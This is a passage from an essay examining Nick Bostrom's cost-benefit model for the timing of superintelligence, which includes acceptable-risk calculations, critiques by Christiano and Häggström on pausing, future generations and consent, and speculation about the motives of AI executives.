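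He thinks safety research will probably progress fastest just after someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards that capability and then pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, the length of the pause depends on safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. These tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

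Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He thinks the least troublesome pause would be one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, but that current leads are only a few months long.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants a pause much sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster from pressing ahead at full speed, and thinks companies should pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. A disaster need not kill everyone, but if it did, a 50% risk would be acceptable in the simple model without discounting but not with a 3% discount rate. If research cut the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait under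 the timing formula would also be more than nine years. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's formula, agree with Christiano about the danger, and support a long delay.

### If the long life might not come

Another generous assumption in the model is that everyone gets the 1,400 years if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone. Bostrom writes that cures for all diseases and restored youth would become "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence guided research. He was more guarded in November. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that he gave a figure of 1,200 to 1,400 years, but stressed that it was hypothetical, assumed an end to deaths from ageing, and had no clinical evidence behind it.

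The following extension of the model, which is not Bostrom's, replaces this assumption with a probability. Let *s* be the chance that a person who survives the launch gets the 1,400 years. For that to happen, the treatment must be possible, arrive before the person dies, and be available to them. Otherwise they live the 40 years they would have had anyway. Launching now raises their life expectancy if

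*(1 − x) · [1,400s + 40(1 − s)] > 40*

which simplifies to *x < 34s / (1 + 34s)*.

| Chance of the long life (*s*) | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% |

The risk a person will accept depends heavily on *s*, which wishful thinking about death would inflate. If the evidence supports 1% and a frightened person believes 10%, the risk they will accept rises from 25% to 77%, or from 0.8% to 7% with discounting. The same wishful thinking could also make them underestimate *x*, which would add to the error.

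It is also uncertain whether *s* is low. A machine far better than people at science would be more likely than people to defeat ageing, and someone aged 30 could wait decades for it to succeed. But an 85-year-old needs a treatment within a few years, and doctors would still have to test it on people. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects American life expectancy to reach only 95 in 2100 even if AI progress is rapid, which suggests a low *s* for most people now alive.

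The highest acceptable risk also depends on what medicine could do without superintelligence. If *s* is 10% but ordinary research has a 5% chance of providing the same long life, that risk falls from 77% to 39%. If the two chances are equal, superintelligence offers no gain in life expectancy to offset the danger. Bostrom agrees that good anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. Someone who wants to defeat ageing can therefore fund rejuvenation research directly and ask AI companies to slow down.

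Promising an even longer life can make up for a small *s*. In 2003, Bostrom imagined people living for perhaps billions of subjective years. Without discounting, even a 1% chance of a billion years would justify almost any risk of extinction. A reader who finds this absurd has a reason to discount the distant future or to doubt that we should maximise life expectancy.

### Children, strangers and consent

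The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people want more than a long life for themselves. He cares about future generations, which the 2026 model leaves out. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, either they don't value the extra centuries much or they care about more than their own survival.

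Bostrom discusses concern for other people who are alive now. A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch of superintelligence may prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, and they may prefer an earlier one for hers. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. The wish that humanity should outlast us can't be cancelled in this way, because the people who would benefit haven't been born and have no opposing wishes.

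How much this wish matters depends on the rest of the model. A mother with 40 years left might value humanity's survival as much as the rest of her own life, and think humanity would be safe without superintelligence. Without discounting, her highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 94%, because she would expect to live 1,400 years if superintelligence went well. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to 28%. Someone who gives humanity's future the weight it had in "Astronomical Waste" would accept almost no avoidable risk.

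Governments' behaviour is mixed evidence of how much people care about future generations. Governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, but also run up debts that later generations will have to pay.

Häggström's other main objection concerns consent. A heart patient decides whether to have his own operation, but if a company launches superintelligence, people who never agreed to the risk may die, including healthy children and people who are content with 85 years. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. The omission seems to be the most serious gap in the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if he has correctly calculated that the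 operation would benefit the patient.

A supporter of building superintelligence soon could answer that a ban also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. A woman of 80 who would gladly take the risk might die during a pause that younger voters chose. But most moral views treat killing people as much harder to justify than failing to develop a technology that might have saved them.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He has also told critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that he isolated it to see what it implies, as he had done with the opposite view in earlier work. Häggström suspects that this approach lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still spreading it. The method is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom does specify "existing people" in the paper's title. But he opens the abstract by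 stating flatly that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and a reader who stops there could easily miss that the comparison depends on leaving out everyone not yet born.

### Who would gain from haste

As a rough rule, delaying the launch of superintelligence by a year improves a person's own chance of survival if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying during that year. For an American, that chance is around 0.1% at age 20, 0.2% at 40 and 5% at 80. Someone with six months to live would lose nearly everything they could hope to gain from the launch, however much safer the delay made it.

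Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so their self-interest also favours an earlier date. If policymakers gave extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society would move earlier too. He considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He replies that extra years often seem unattractive in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Many old people want to live even under present conditions. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

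People do not always favour the timeline for superintelligence that would suit someone their age. Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from speed than most people alive, yet he finds the case for building it soon abhorrent. Kurzweil and Geoffrey Hinton are both 78. Kurzweil is counting on AI to keep him alive, while Hinton has spent recent years warning that it could wipe out humanity.

A cryonics customer who expects to be revived can wait for safer AI. If he still demands that AI be built quickly because of his own mortality, he may have less confidence in cryonics than he claims.

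### The motives of people who build AI

Fear of one's own death and concern about other people's deaths can both make someone want AI soon. To tell these motives apart, we could ask an AI executive to imagine that the law barred everyone at the company from ever receiving life-extending treatment. An executive who wanted to save the 170,000 people who die each day would still be in a hurry, while one who mainly wanted to save himself would lose interest.

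Dario Amodei's public statements are mostly about other people. In a 2024 essay he predicted that powerful AI could compress a century of biological progress into about a decade, bringing prevention or cures for most cancers, nearly all infectious diseases and Alzheimer's, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. His father's death suggests a motive of grief, or sympathy for other patients. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the dangers of AI, including misalignment, misuse and the concentration of power. Häggström finds the list of dangers almost overwhelming, and is dismayed that Amodei still insists on going ahead. He thinks Amodei is "highly motivated", probably more by glory and ambition than by money, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. This is one critic's opinion of Amodei's character, and fear of death is not among the motives he names.

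Kurzweil, who has worked at Google since 2012, is better evidence for the fear theory because he has said that he is afraid of dying and expects AI to save him. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. He may want those years for himself, but he could also have invested to make money or to help other people. The investment also supports a route to longer life that might work without superintelligence.

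Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, gives ideology a larger role. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that a group of related movements, including transhumanism, drives the race to build human-level AI by promising a technological utopia. Transhumanism promises an escape from death, but like the apocalyptic ideas Geraci studied, it can spread to people who don't especially fear death.

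A person can hate death without wanting to rush to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky has never accepted death, yet he and his co-author Nate Soares now call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually.

Someone who strongly fears his own death has reason to fear an AI that might kill everyone. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, when the chance of dying in the next year is about 0.2%. An executive of that age who cared only about his own survival should accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If he thinks the risk is 10%, safety researchers would need to reduce it by only a fiftieth. An executive who refuses such a delay might believe that a rival would launch anyway, or that another year of research would achieve almost nothing. He might also want the money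 or glory of being first. Fear of death would explain his refusal only if it had led him to misjudge the risk.
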